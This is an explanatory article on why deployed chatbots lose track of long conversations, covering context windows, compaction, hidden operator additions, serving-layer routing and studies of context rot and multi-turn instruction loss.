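# Why deployed chatbots lose the thread of long conversations: context limits and hidden interventions

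## What a chatbot reads before each reply

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude is built around a large language model, a program that produces text by continuing the text it receives. People use chatbots for work that runs to hundreds or thousands of messages, such as serial stories, coding projects and long personal conversations. Many report coherence loss, in which the chatbot forgets or contradicts details the conversation had already settled, or makes up false versions of them. For example, a character who died in chapter two might appear alive in chapter nine. Others report drift, a change in the chatbot's manner partway through, or a failure to keep following an instruction it had followed for an hour.

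Both failures sometimes come from something close to the model running out of memory, but they can have other causes. The text that reaches the model is separate from the conversation on the user's screen. The operator, the company that runs the product, uses software to assemble a new input for every reply and then runs the model on that input. The dead character may come back because the model handled a long input badly, because the software had removed chapter two, or because a server was faulty. The user sees the same result in each case. The question is which cause is responsible in a given conversation, and how much anyone outside the company can find out.

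### No memory between replies

A language model works on tokens, units of text that are often a word or part of a word. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. Software converts the input into whole numbers, each standing for a token in the model's vocabulary. The model then produces more numbers one at a time, and software converts them back into the text the user sees.

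The model keeps nothing after it finishes a reply. For the next reply, the product sends the whole conversation again in order, with the new message at the end. Engineers call this arrangement stateless. *Using the Messages API*, Anthropic's guide for programmers who connect their own software to Claude, describes it as the default and notes that the earlier replies in the history therefore need not come from Claude. A programmer can write both sides of a conversation that never took place, and the model will continue from there. Batitskaia (2026) points out in *A model remembers nothing* that the model has nothing to check the history against.

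Some services now store the conversation on the operator's side, but this gives the model no memory. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, the company introduced "message threads" in a test version on 2 November 2026; a program using them sends only the new message, and Anthropic's server keeps the rest until five minutes after the last request. Batitskaia explains that the server reassembles the whole conversation before the model runs, so the feature reduces the data sent over the network, not what the model reads. OpenAI has a comparable option and still bills every earlier token in the chain as input.

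The context window limits how much can go into one request. It is the largest number of tokens a model can take into account at once, counting its input and its reply. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists a million tokens for chats with the newest models, 500,000 for several older ones and 200,000 for the rest, and equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages. A model's window can also vary by product. Claude Opus 4.6 has 500,000 tokens in the chat app, a million in Claude Code (the company's coding assistant, where users on some plans must turn on the larger window) and 200,000 in Claude Cowork. Users therefore can't tell from the largest window advertised for a model how much of a conversation a particular product will pass on.

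### The parts of one request

The product layer, the software that assembles the request, uses roughly the same parts everywhere, though the order at the top varies. OpenAI's server puts its system message before the tool descriptions, while Anthropic's puts the tool descriptions first.

The system prompt is a set of instructions that the operator places before the conversation, usually out of the user's sight. It sets the chatbot's tone and limits, and much of it can be mundane. For example, the system prompt Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.5 includes an instruction to send people who ask about prices or message limits to the company's support site.

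Tool descriptions list the actions the model can request, such as a web search. Each description is text that takes up room in the context window, even if the model never uses the tool. Bolin prints the Codex entry for running commands, which has a name, a sentence of explanation, and fields for the command, the folder and a time limit.

Many products add saved memories next. A chatbot can greet a user by name after a month away because it has been given a note containing the name. Claude Code keeps a file of the model's own notes from previous sessions and loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, whichever comes first.

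The conversation history comes next. It includes the visible exchange, along with images, documents, tool output and, on some models, the reasoning that the model wrote before its earlier answers. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, recent Opus and Sonnet models receive their earlier reasoning again by default, but Anthropic's server removes it for older Opus and Sonnet models and for the small Haiku models.

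The operator can also add text during a conversation. According to Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes*, a guide for companies that build on Claude, this text takes precedence over the user's messages where the two conflict, and it overrides the original system prompt from that point on. Anthropic's suggested uses include changing the policy or persona mid-session and adding a reminder that stays in the model's input for only one turn. Anthropic adds that it trains Claude to resist instructions that appear to work against the user, even when they have this level of authority. Added text that the product does not show to the user is a backend injection. Anthropic's long-conversation reminder was an example.

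The user's newest message comes at or near the end of all this. In Anthropic's interface, an operator's addition must come directly after a user's message or a tool's result, so the last thing the model reads before replying may be something the user did not write.

### When the window fills

Suppose a chatbot has a context window of 200,000 tokens. The system prompt, tool descriptions and saved memories take up 25,000, and the product reserves 15,000 for the reply, including any reasoning before it. That leaves 160,000 for the conversation. Suppose also that each turn uses 1,000 tokens, 200 for the user's message and 800 for the answer.

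| Turn | Fixed parts | History | New message | Set aside for reply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25,000 | 0 | 200 | 15,000 | 40,200 |
| 80 | 25,000 | 79,000 | 200 | 15,000 | 119,200 |
| 160 | 25,000 | 159,000 | 200 | 15,000 | 199,200 |
| 161 | 25,000 | 160,000 | 200 | 15,000 | 200,200 |

At turn 161 the request is 200 tokens too long, so old text must be removed. The conversation then fills about 400 pages, a length a casual user will never reach but a devoted writer of serial fiction can reach in a few weeks. A user who pastes in a 40,000-token document reaches the limit 40 turns sooner. A million-token window with the same fixed parts has room for 960 turns.

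A product's developers mostly decide what happens at the limit. By default, Anthropic's programming interface returns an error, rather than silently discarding text, if the input alone is larger than the window. If the input fits but the reply reaches the limit, newer models stop in the middle of the reply. In the example, a product that ignored its own reserve could continue until turn 176, when the input alone would exceed 200,000 tokens and the interface would reject it. The conversation can continue beyond that only if the history is shortened, either by removing the oldest text as new text arrives (a rolling window) or by replacing it with a summary (compaction).

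The model processes the fixed parts and the full history again at every turn. Over the 160 turns that fit, a conversation of 160,000 tokens therefore requires about 16.8 million tokens of input. Prompt caching avoids most of this repeated work by storing the computation for the opening of a request and reusing it when the next request begins with exactly the same tokens. If anything in that opening changes, the service must redo the computation from that point on. The stored computation also expires quickly. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* gives a lifetime of five minutes, or an hour if the customer pays for it.

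Caching saves money and time, but the reused tokens still count toward the context window. It also affects how operators change a running conversation. If they edit the system prompt at turn 100, they pay to process a hundred turns again, whereas adding a new instruction at the end costs almost nothing extra. Anthropic recommends adding at the end for this reason, and Bolin reports that OpenAI's Codex handles most settings changes by appending a message. Shortening the history also requires reprocessing. Earendil's *How Compaction Works in Pi* (2026), about the coding assistant Pi, shows that after a summary replaces the old turns, the service can reuse only the system prompt and the tools. Even the recent turns that Pi keeps word for word must be processed again, because different text now precedes them. Cutting one old turn at every new message would require this reprocessing each time,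 which may be part of why coding assistants tend to summarise a great deal at once and then leave the history alone.

### Three places where a fault can arise

Suppose a user mentions a sister called Ana at turn 12, and at turn 300 the chatbot calls her Maria.

The model may have received turn 12 intact in its input and failed to use it. Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall fall as the number of tokens grows. The user can see the wrong answer and scroll up to the right one, but can't tell from the screen whether the right one was in the input.

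The product layer may also have removed turn 12, or summarised it in a sentence that left out the name. Whether the user can tell depends on the product. Claude's chat app summarises earlier messages as the context window fills, for paying users who have code execution switched on. These users may see a message about Claude "organizing its thoughts", but they can still scroll through the complete transcript, so they can easily assume that the model still receives all of it.

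Coding assistants disclose more, but users still see only a small share of what the model reads. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* simulates a session in Claude Code and labels every item by what appears in the user's terminal. Before the user types anything, 7,850 tokens have loaded, none of them displayed; the user's first request adds 45. Over the whole session, the main window takes in about 22,200 tokens. The terminal shows roughly a sixth of these in full, represents nearly half by a one-line notice, such as the name of a file the model has opened, and does not show the remaining third or so at all. Little of this is secret, and some of the undisplayed text comes from files that the user wrote and can open at any time. But Bolin notes that OpenAI's server controls the content of the system message, so that even a programmer who runs Codex from its public source code does not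 set every word the model receives.

The third possibility is the serving layer, the machines and code that run the model and choose which server or model handles a request. This automatic choice, called routing, can send a message to a different model from the one before, as OpenAI did with some sensitive ChatGPT conversations, or to a faulty server. Caching gives operators a reason to keep a conversation on the same machine, since the stored computation is there. Vaughan (2026), in *Prompt Caching in Codex CLI*, reports that OpenAI picks the machine using a code computed from roughly the first 256 tokens of the request, which seldom change during a conversation. If that machine has a fault, the same user may run into it repeatedly while others see nothing wrong.

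Ordinary users see almost nothing of the serving layer except slow replies and error messages. Programmers who call a model directly see somewhat more, because each response from Anthropic's interface includes a model name and the number of tokens in the input, though it does not identify the machine. A hidden intervention is a change that an operator makes to a running conversation without disclosing it, whether by adding text, deleting text or switching models. Users can find it very hard to distinguish such a change from a decline in the model itself.

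Early mass-market chatbots already had this problem. In February 2023, about a week after Microsoft opened a chatbot in its Bing search engine to a limited group of testers, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* reported that in sessions of 15 or more questions Bing could become repetitive or slip into a tone its designers had not intended. It gave two causes: very long sessions could "confuse the model on what questions it is answering", and the model tended to mirror the user's tone. On 17 February (the date given in Tech Wire Asia's *Why is Microsoft limiting Bing chatbot to only five questions per session?*), Microsoft capped chats at five turns per session and 50 per day, and had users clear the context before starting a new topic. Microsoft described the problem as a weakness of the model, but within days it also changed the software around the model. gHacks' *Bing Chat AI's new tagging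 system improves interactions significantly* (2023) reported that the new software labelled the parts of the input because the model had sometimes confused what the user had said with what it had said itself. Microsoft executive Mikhail Parakhin called the labels a precondition for longer chats. By 1 June the limit was 30 turns per conversation, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* (2023). Microsoft's posts included no measurements to show how much of the confusion came from the length of the chats and how much from the missing labels.

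## Tests of input length on its own, from hidden facts to whole novels

A chatbot that calls Ana "Maria" at turn 300 may still have received turn 12, where she gave her name, in its input. Researchers can study this failure separately from the others by calling a model directly, which lets them control nearly everything it reads. They ask the same question about a short text and then about a long one. No product layer drops or summarises any of the text, so if the answers about the long text are reliably worse, the likely cause is the model.

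By June 2025, users had a name for the effect, "context rot", which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) credits to Workaccount2, a commenter on the forum Hacker News. The commenter had noticed that answers from Google's Gemini 2.5 got worse from about 100,000 tokens, especially when the conversation was full of distractions and dead ends. To cope, they started new conversations from a summary of the old one. The phrase now means any decline in a model's performance as its input grows, including declines that begin long before the context window is full.

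### Chroma's experiments

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) appeared a month later and covered 18 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Chroma sells retrieval software, which searches a large collection of text for the passages relevant to a question so that the model can read only those. The company therefore gains if customers believe that long inputs are unreliable, but it published its code, so anyone can rerun the tests.

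The usual test of long input at the time was the "needle in a haystack", in which the tester hides one sentence in a long, unrelated text and asks about it. Most models scored almost perfectly, but the question usually shared its wording with the hidden sentence, so a model could succeed by matching words. In other tests, the task itself got harder as the input got longer. One asks the model to trace connections through a network, and a longer input means a bigger network. Chroma kept the question and the hidden sentence fixed and added only irrelevant text. It tried eight lengths and eleven positions for the sentence, and made 194,480 calls to the models. GPT-4.1 graded the answers, using a prompt that Chroma had revised until the model's grades matched human grades more than 99% of the time.

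The first experiment varied how closely the hidden sentence resembled the question. One question was "What was the best writing advice I got from my college classmate?" Chroma wrote eight answers to it, some close to its wording and some much vaguer. Software that compares meanings scored their resemblance to the question between 0.445 and 0.775, where 1 would be identical. In short texts, the better models found even the vague answers. As the text grew, accuracy fell for both kinds, but faster for the vague ones. The questions themselves can't have been too hard, since the same models had answered them correctly in short texts. People rarely repeat their own wording from two hundred messages ago, so the results for vague answers probably better reflect real conversations.

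The second experiment added distractors, sentences that resemble the answer but are wrong. One gave advice from a professor instead of the classmate, and another gave the classmate's worst advice. One distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the drop was larger in longer texts. When they failed, Claude models tended to reply that they could find no answer, while GPT models more often gave a wrong answer confidently. A user would probably call the first forgetting and the second making things up, though the cause might be the same.

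Chroma also varied the surrounding text. Among essays that often discussed writing, models had more trouble finding a sentence about writing than one about search software. Among research papers, the sentence's topic made almost no difference, and Chroma drew no general conclusion from only two collections. When Chroma shuffled the sentences of the surrounding text into random order, all 18 models did better than on the coherent original. Chroma had expected the reverse, since a stray sentence should stand out in a coherent essay, and it offers no firm explanation.

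The questions in the test closest to ordinary chatbot use came from LongMemEval, a collection of long chat histories with questions about them. Chroma kept 306 questions after removing faulty ones. Each model answered once with the full history, about 113,000 tokens on average, and once with only the relevant passages, about 300 tokens. Every model did much better with the short version. Reasoning before the answer helped with both versions but did not close the gap. Claude models had the widest gap, mostly because they declined to answer. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the history didn't give the dates of a gardening workshop and a tomato planting, although it gave both.

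Chroma's commercial interest matters most in this comparison. The short version contained the right passages because people had already labelled them, whereas a real search tool would miss some and include irrelevant ones. The gap is therefore closer to the gain from perfect retrieval than to what any product would deliver. The two versions also differ in more than length, because the model has to find the relevant passages in the full history.

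In the last experiment, the models had to copy a list that repeated one word up to 10,000 times and contained a single odd word, such as "apples" in a run of "apple". All of them got worse as the list grew, and they placed the odd word correctly most often when it came early. Some kept repeating the common word until they reached their output limit. Gemini 2.5 Pro began to produce unrelated strings at around 500 to 750 words, and the small model Qwen3-8B stopped partway through a 5,000-word list and wrote that it needed to "chill out". Claude Opus 4 declined 2.89% of the tasks, in some cases over copyright, and Chroma left those out of the scores. Longer lists arguably also make the task itself harder, because the model has to write as much as it reads and, in effect, keep count.

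### Padding with nothing

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) isolated length more strictly in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They took short arithmetic, general-knowledge and programming problems that models usually solve, and put up to 30,000 tokens of filler between the facts at the start of the input and the question at the end. In a separate run, they asked two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to recite the facts and the question word for word. With 30,000 tokens of essays as filler, Llama recited 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems exactly, about as many as without the filler, but its accuracy on the same problems dropped by 24.2%.

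They then replaced the essays with blank space. In one example, the input sets x1 to 100, x2 equal to x1, and x3 to x2 plus 46. Without padding, the model gives the correct answer, 146. With 25,000 blank tokens before the question, it works out that x2 is 100 but writes three steps later that it does not have the value of x2. Finally, the researchers masked the filler, which blocked the model from using it. Llama's score on adding three numbers from a list of fifty fell from 97% to 47% with 30,000 masked tokens, and Mistral's fell from 66% to 32%.

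Larger commercial models lost less accuracy. With 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 got every addition right. On school mathematics, Gemini's score rose by 6.2 points and GPT-4o's fell by 7. The published results for Claude are identical for two unrelated tasks, which looks like a copying error. The researchers did not test recitation on the commercial models, which sometimes refused to do it, so the claim of perfect retrieval is based on only two small models.

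They also tried a remedy that helps test whether input length itself is the cause. The model first copies out the relevant facts, then solves the problem from the copy alone. With 26,250 tokens of essays as filler, this method raised Mistral's mathematics score from 35.5% to 66.7%, close to the 70.6% it reached with no filler.

*Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026), by a different group, found a related failure in four leading open models searching for information over many steps. As material built up in the input, the models gave up or settled for an uncertain answer too early. Removing some of the material showed that the accumulated text was connected to this behaviour.

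This independent work supports Chroma's main finding but gives less support to the idea that retrieval software is a general solution. Guo, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Decomposition*, compared methods that split a long text or fetch pieces of it, and found that these methods did worse on documents whose parts depend heavily on one another. A serial story is that kind of document. The passage where a character loses a key may share no words with the scene, forty pages later, where the character needs to open the door.

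### Why extra text might do harm

One proposed mechanism is that relevant tokens get too little of the model's attention when the input is long. Attention is the calculation by which a language model draws on earlier tokens. For each token it processes, the model gives every token so far a relevance score and converts the scores into weights that add up to one. A token's weight is *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power of its score, divided by the sum of the same quantity for all tokens. Suppose one relevant token scores 8 and every other token scores 0. Among 1,000 tokens, the relevant one gets 75% of the weight. Among 100,000, it gets 3%, because the tiny weights of the other tokens add up. It would need a score of about 12.6 to get back to 75%. Real models run many such calculations in parallel and can learn to give very high scores, so these numbers only illustrate the problem.

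The masking experiment tested whether diluted attention explains the drop in scores. Masked tokens get no attention weight, so they can't dilute anything, yet Llama's addition score still fell by 50 points. Dilution can't be the whole explanation, at least in those two models.

A second explanation is that models, which process information about each token's position, may handle some positions or distances less well. Masking does not rule this out, because it leaves the distance between the facts and the question unchanged. Du and colleagues checked for this by placing the facts directly before the question, with the blank space ahead of both. Scores still fell by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral. They concluded that the length of the input does harm by itself, whatever the distance. But they did not mask the blank space in that run, so attention could still spread over it. The two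 experiments show that distance can hurt when no other text competes for attention, and that extra text can hurt when the distance is short. Neither removed both factors at once, so a separate effect of length remains unproven.

Researchers call another position effect "lost in the middle", after a 2024 paper by Nelson Liu and colleagues. In this effect, models make better use of facts near the beginning or end of the input than of facts in the middle. Guo and colleagues still described it as a problem in July 2026. But Chroma found no notable difference between the eleven positions it tested when the task was to find a single sentence. The effect seems to depend on the task and the model, so a fact's being in the middle is a weak explanation for any particular lapse.

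Interference from similar text has better experimental support. In Chroma's tests, distractors hurt performance more than irrelevant text alone did, and their effect was greater in longer inputs. Long conversations produce such distractors naturally. If a user mentions a sister called Ana and later an aunt called Maria, the model has to choose between two female relatives, and a serial story may put the same characters in the same kitchen thirty times. These experiments show how interference affects the model's answers, but not how it arises inside the model.

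The last explanation is that models may have had little practice at connecting distant parts of a text. Hamilton, Hicke and colleagues (2025) note in *Too Long, Didn't Model* that developers often train a model first on stretches of 4,096 tokens, roughly one chapter of an English novel, and extend it to longer texts afterwards. Du and colleagues think this lack of practice explains their masking result, but they take the idea from earlier papers and did not test it. Testing it would require training otherwise identical models on different proportions of long text. Chroma's results for Alibaba's Qwen models are hard to interpret for a related reason. Chroma used an add-on technique to extend the models' limit from 32,768 tokens to 131,072, so any decline beyond 32,768 tokens could come from that technique.

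### Keeping track of a novel

A reader of a novel has to keep track of where the characters are and who has died, and finding a single sentence is only a small part of that work. Hamilton and colleagues at Cornell University built a test of this from forty public-domain novels, ten in each of four length bands from under 32,000 tokens to over 128,000. The models had to summarise the plot in one sentence per chapter, give the last known location of every character, and estimate how much time had passed in the story. The researchers asked each question about the first quarter, half, three quarters or whole of the book, to see whether a model could describe the story as it stood at that point without drawing on later events.

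Paying people to annotate forty novels would have cost too much, so the researchers had no correct answers to compare with. They asked each model about every chapter separately, combined the answers, and measured how closely the same model's answers about the whole book matched them. A score of 1 means full agreement. The test measures whether a model stays consistent as the text grows, so a model that misread every chapter in the same way both times would still score well.

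| Model | Task | Under 32,000 tokens | 32,000–64,000 | 64,000–128,000 | Over 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Summary | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4.1 | Locations | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Summary | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Locations | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| DeepSeek V3 | Summary | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| DeepSeek V3 | Locations | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
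| Gemma 3 27b | Summary | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.16 | – |
| Gemma 3 27b | Locations | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.01 | – |

Hamilton and colleagues tested seven models, all from early 2025. GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout summarised the longest novels as consistently as the shortest, and Gemini 2.0 Flash more or less did too. The consistency of DeepSeek V3 and Gemma 3 collapsed to about the level of two summaries paired at random, or below it. The paper's conclusion that none of the seven kept a stable understanding beyond 64,000 tokens is therefore too broad for summaries.

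The conclusion fits the location task better, although scores there were poor at every length, with no model above 0.27 even on short novels. Longer novels probably also have more characters to place, so difficulty varied with length, whereas Chroma's main tests held it constant. The time estimates are weak evidence of how well the models read, because the models did about as well when given only the title and author.

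The cleanest evidence about length comes from a variation in which the researchers cut off the novel at the point they were asking about. A model asked about the first quarter of a novel did better when it received only that quarter, and the gain was largest for the longest books. The extra text was the rest of the same story, with the same characters, so it could easily have interfered. Putting each chapter in its own message made little consistent difference, but that finding does not extend to splitting a task's instructions over several messages.

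### Stories the models write themselves

When a user writes a serial with a chatbot, the model must stay consistent with text it produced itself. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Stories*, gave models up to 2,000 prompts, each asking for a story of 8,000 to 10,000 words, and counted the contradictions. They used a second model, o4-mini, to extract passages that might conflict, compare them in pairs and quote both sides of every contradiction it reported.

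GPT-5 with reasoning had the fewest detected errors, at 0.113 per 10,000 words, or about nine in every hundred stories. Gemini 2.5 Pro had 0.305, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 0.520, and MiniMax-M1, the weakest general-purpose model, had 3.447. Most errors concerned facts and details, such as a character's name or appearance, or the timeline.

The true rates are probably higher. The researchers tested the checker on 200 stories containing 1,000 planted errors. It found 55% of them, and about 88% of its reports were correct. If natural errors are as easy to catch as planted ones, the real number is about 1.6 times the number detected. Two professional web novelists who read the same stories did far worse than the checker, so readers who complain that a chatbot contradicts itself may be noticing only some of the contradictions. However, the checker mistakes deliberate twists for errors, which inflates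 its count.

Li and colleagues report that the number of errors rises roughly in proportion to the number of words, which is what one would expect if the model's reliability did not change with length. A writer who makes one error every 10,000 words will make two in 20,000. Context rot would mean more errors per word, and the evidence for that in generated stories is weak. *ConWriter* (2026), which also measured errors per word, predicted a higher rate in longer stories, but found that some models had a lower rate in stories four times as long. It cautions that its sample was limited, and that a few errors spread over a longer text produce a low rate in any case.

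Li and colleagues compared seven types of error and found the widest gap between a fact and its contradiction in geography, where it averaged 31% of the story's length. In a 9,000-word story, that is about 2,800 words, or some 3,600 tokens. For slips in narrative perspective, the gap was less than 5%. In a story of that length, both gaps are less than 2% of a 200,000-token context window. A chatbot that moves a village from the coast to the mountains within a single evening's writing may therefore have had the whole story in its input, and that input was quite possibly not unusually long.

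Li and colleagues also looked for warning signs of errors in two open Qwen models. Uncertainty in the choice of the next token was 12% higher in one model and 19% higher in the other in passages with errors than in their stories as a whole. They suggest that software could monitor this uncertainty and trigger a check. But each story in the benchmark came from a single request, so it doesn't test what happens in a shared serial, where the user adds facts, changes course and sometimes misremembers.

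### Scores from the second half of 2026

The models in Chroma's study are now well behind the best. Newer models have improved most on MRCR, a test that resembles a long chat and measures how well a model finds text among distractors. Chroma describes it as a search for one reply in a long conversation that contains several similar requests. If a user has asked for eight poems about tapirs, for example, the model might have to reproduce the third.

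*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of that model, gives results for its version with eight similar items. Agentpedia, a website about AI models, reports Anthropic's results on GraphWalks, where a model traces connections through a network.

| Model | Test | Shorter input | Longer input |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | MRCR | 100% (256,000–512,000 tokens) | 96.3% (512,000–1 million) |
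| GPT-5.6 Sol | MRCR | 91.5% (256,000–512,000) | 73.8% (512,000–1 million) |
| Claude Mythos 5 | GraphWalks | 91.1 (256,000) | 79.4 (1 million) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | GraphWalks | 85.9 (256,000) | 68.1 (1 million) |

Progress on MRCR has been fast. Aigazine, a news site, reported scores of 78.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 with a million tokens and around 18.5% for earlier Claude models. After Astra's results, Willison (2026) wrote in *GPT-6 Astra* that OpenAI "may have vanquished" one of the long-standing problems with long input. GraphWalks scores still drop at a million tokens, partly because the network grows with the input and makes the task harder.

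Anthropic's newer models are hard to place on this scale. OpenAI's table has no MRCR scores for Claude or Gemini models. The only long-context test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 is ProgramBench, in which a model rebuilds a program from its finished form and its documentation. Fable 5.1 scored 87.6%, Fable 5 scored 86.3% and Opus 5 scored 85.4%. Some of the Fable 5.1 runs filled the entire million-token window, but Anthropic gives one average for all lengths, so readers can't tell whether the model did worse on longer runs.

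Models also find a passage more easily than they work with it. *GPT-6 Astra*, a page by Opper, which sells access to many models, lists the model at 81% on an independent test of reasoning over long text, well below its MRCR scores. The tests differ in other ways too, so the gap is only suggestive, but Du and colleagues found the same pattern in much weaker models.

The thresholds from 2025 are therefore out of date for the strongest models, at least for finding things. Gemma 3 and Gemini 2.5 had trouble at 64,000 or 100,000 tokens, but GPT-6 Astra does not. Length can still degrade an answer, though less than before, since even Astra loses a few points in the last half-million tokens. MRCR tests whether a model can reproduce a reply that is already in the conversation. A perfect score is therefore little evidence that the model would keep track of a dozen characters as they move around,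 as in the location task from the novels, or avoid contradicting a story it is still writing.

For a lapse like the one with Ana, the new scores shift suspicion from the model toward the product. At 1,000 tokens a turn, 300 turns come to 300,000 tokens. Many 2025 models could not have read that much at once, and those that could might well have lost the name. Astra reproduced the right item every time at that length. If it calls Ana "Maria", the first thing to check is whether the product sent it turn 12. OpenAI notes that its test results may differ slightly from ChatGPT's output because ChatGPT uses different system prompts and tools.

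## Tests of instructions spread over several messages

In the tests so far, the model had all the information it needed from the start, and the difficulty came from the amount of text around it. But people usually ask a chatbot for something in a sentence, read the reply, and then mention a requirement they left out. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) took tasks that models often do well and supplied the same information one piece at a time. Scores fell by 39% on average.

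Researchers from Microsoft and Salesforce released a first version of the paper in May 2025. Microsoft's *Lost in Conversation* (2026), the page for the public code, lists a Best Paper Award at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference.

### Cutting up an instruction

One of the instructions is a school maths problem. Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour for a fight with his sister, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he needs to reach 60. The researchers cut the problem into five pieces, which they call shards. Lightly reworded, the pieces are:

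1. How long until Jay is ready for the snowball fight?
2. The fight is against his sister.
3. He makes 20 snowballs an hour.
4. He wants 60 altogether.
5. Every 15 minutes, 2 of them melt.

The first piece of the instruction always gives the overall goal, and each later piece adds a fact. In one example, Jay wants 60 snowballs and makes 20 an hour, but some melt, so he gains only 12 an hour and needs five hours. A model that answers before the last piece, which mentions the melting, will probably say three.

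Laban and colleagues prepared 90 to 120 instructions for each of six tasks and checked every set of pieces by hand. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played the user in most of the tasks. After each reply, it chose the piece that fitted best and reworded it casually, revealing at most one per message. The model under test was not told that more information was coming. The conversation ended when the model gave a correct answer or the pieces ran out, and only its best answer counted. This rule favours the split conversations, because a model that receives the whole instruction gets one try.

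A lower score could still come from the rewording, since cutting up a text can lose information. The researchers therefore ran a control in which the model received all the reworded pieces in one message, as a bulleted list. If a model does well with the list but badly when the same pieces arrive separately, the rewording can't be the main cause of the lower score.

Scores with the list averaged about 95% of scores with the original instruction. That figure is partly a result of selection, because the researchers had discarded any instruction whose list version scored below 80% of the original in a trial. But discarding those instructions also makes the comparison between the list and the split conversation cleaner. The results for GPT-4.1, on a scale from 0 to 100, were typical:

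| Task | Whole instruction | All pieces in one message | One piece per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Commands to other software | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Table captions | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| School maths | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Summaries with citations | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

The full experiment covered 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations. Every model did worse on every task when the instruction came in pieces, and strong and weak models lost about the same share of their scores. Reasoning before answering did not prevent the loss, since the two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost 36% and 39%.

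Translation, which the researchers tested separately, was an exception. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated a document about as well two sentences at a time as all at once, probably because they could translate each pair without revising the earlier ones. Performance seems to drop only on tasks where a new piece of information changes the whole answer. Serial fiction is partly like this, but Laban and colleagues left out creative writing because it is hard to score.

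### Good runs and bad runs

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same instruction can succeed once and fail the next time. The researchers ran each instruction ten times in each version and defined two measures. Aptitude is the 90th percentile of the ten scores, roughly what the model achieves on a good run. Unreliability is the 90th percentile minus the 10th, the gap between a good run and a bad one. They averaged both measures over all the instructions.

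The paper illustrates the difference with an imaginary model that attempts ten instructions ten times each:

| Results | Average score | Aptitude | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole: nine instructions always right, one never | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Split: six always right, four never | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Split: nine right in six or seven runs out of ten, one never | 60 | 90 | 90 |

Both split versions average 60. Trying again will often work if the model fails on some runs and not others, but it won't help if the model always fails on the same four instructions.

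The measured loss was mostly inconsistency between runs. Splitting the instruction over several messages lowered aptitude by 16% on average and raised unreliability by 112%. GPT-4.1's aptitude fell from 82 to 71, while the gap between its good and bad runs widened from 14 points to 47.

However, the definitions exaggerate the contrast. On four of the six tasks, answers are scored as either right or wrong, and two successes in ten runs are enough for an aptitude of 100. A model could go from ten successes to two on the same instruction without losing any aptitude. The small drop in aptitude therefore shows only that models could still do most of these tasks some of the time.

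### Too short to fill the window

A full context window can't explain the loss, because no task needed more than 20,000 tokens and most conversations fitted within 8,000, which is 4% of a 200,000-token window.

The models also became less reliable as soon as an instruction was spread over two messages. In a side experiment, the researchers split 31 complex instructions into two to eight pieces. GPT-4o's unreliability was 19 points with everything in one message, 49 with two pieces and 71 with eight. Laban and colleagues conclude that the number of pieces makes little difference after the first split. The GPT-4o-mini results, 45 points with two pieces and 56 with eight, fit that conclusion better than the GPT-4o results do.

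### Guesses that stay in the conversation

In one published conversation, a user asks Llama-3.1-8B for the total calories in Andrew's pastries and gives no other details. The model invents four pastries, including a chocolate croissant, and makes up calories for them. The user then supplies the real facts one by one. Andrew made 200 mini cinnamon rolls and 300 mini blueberry muffins, a mini pastry has a third of the calories of a normal one, and a normal cinnamon roll has 600 calories and a normal blueberry muffin 450. The model never drops the invented pastries, and when told about the mini sizes, it shrinks the croissant too. It eventually gets 40,000 calories for the rolls and 45,000 for the muffins, but its last answer is 45,000 instead of the total, 85,000. A user might well call this forgetting, but the whole exchange was still in the model's input.

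In Laban and colleagues' simulations, Python and maths conversations averaged 30.9 points when the model first offered an answer in the opening fifth, and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. Answers also grew longer as the model patched earlier attempts, and even correct Python programs were 27% longer than when the model had the whole instruction at once. When models summarised documents that arrived in eight batches, 20% of their citations were to documents in the newest batch and only 8% each to those in the second and third. On five of the six tasks, conversations with longer replies scored lower.

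These are correlations, and the problems on which models answer too early may be harder. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of old replies directly in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*. They reran the benchmark on five models, including the newer GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. They then replaced every reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged" in the finished conversations, and had the model answer the final message again.

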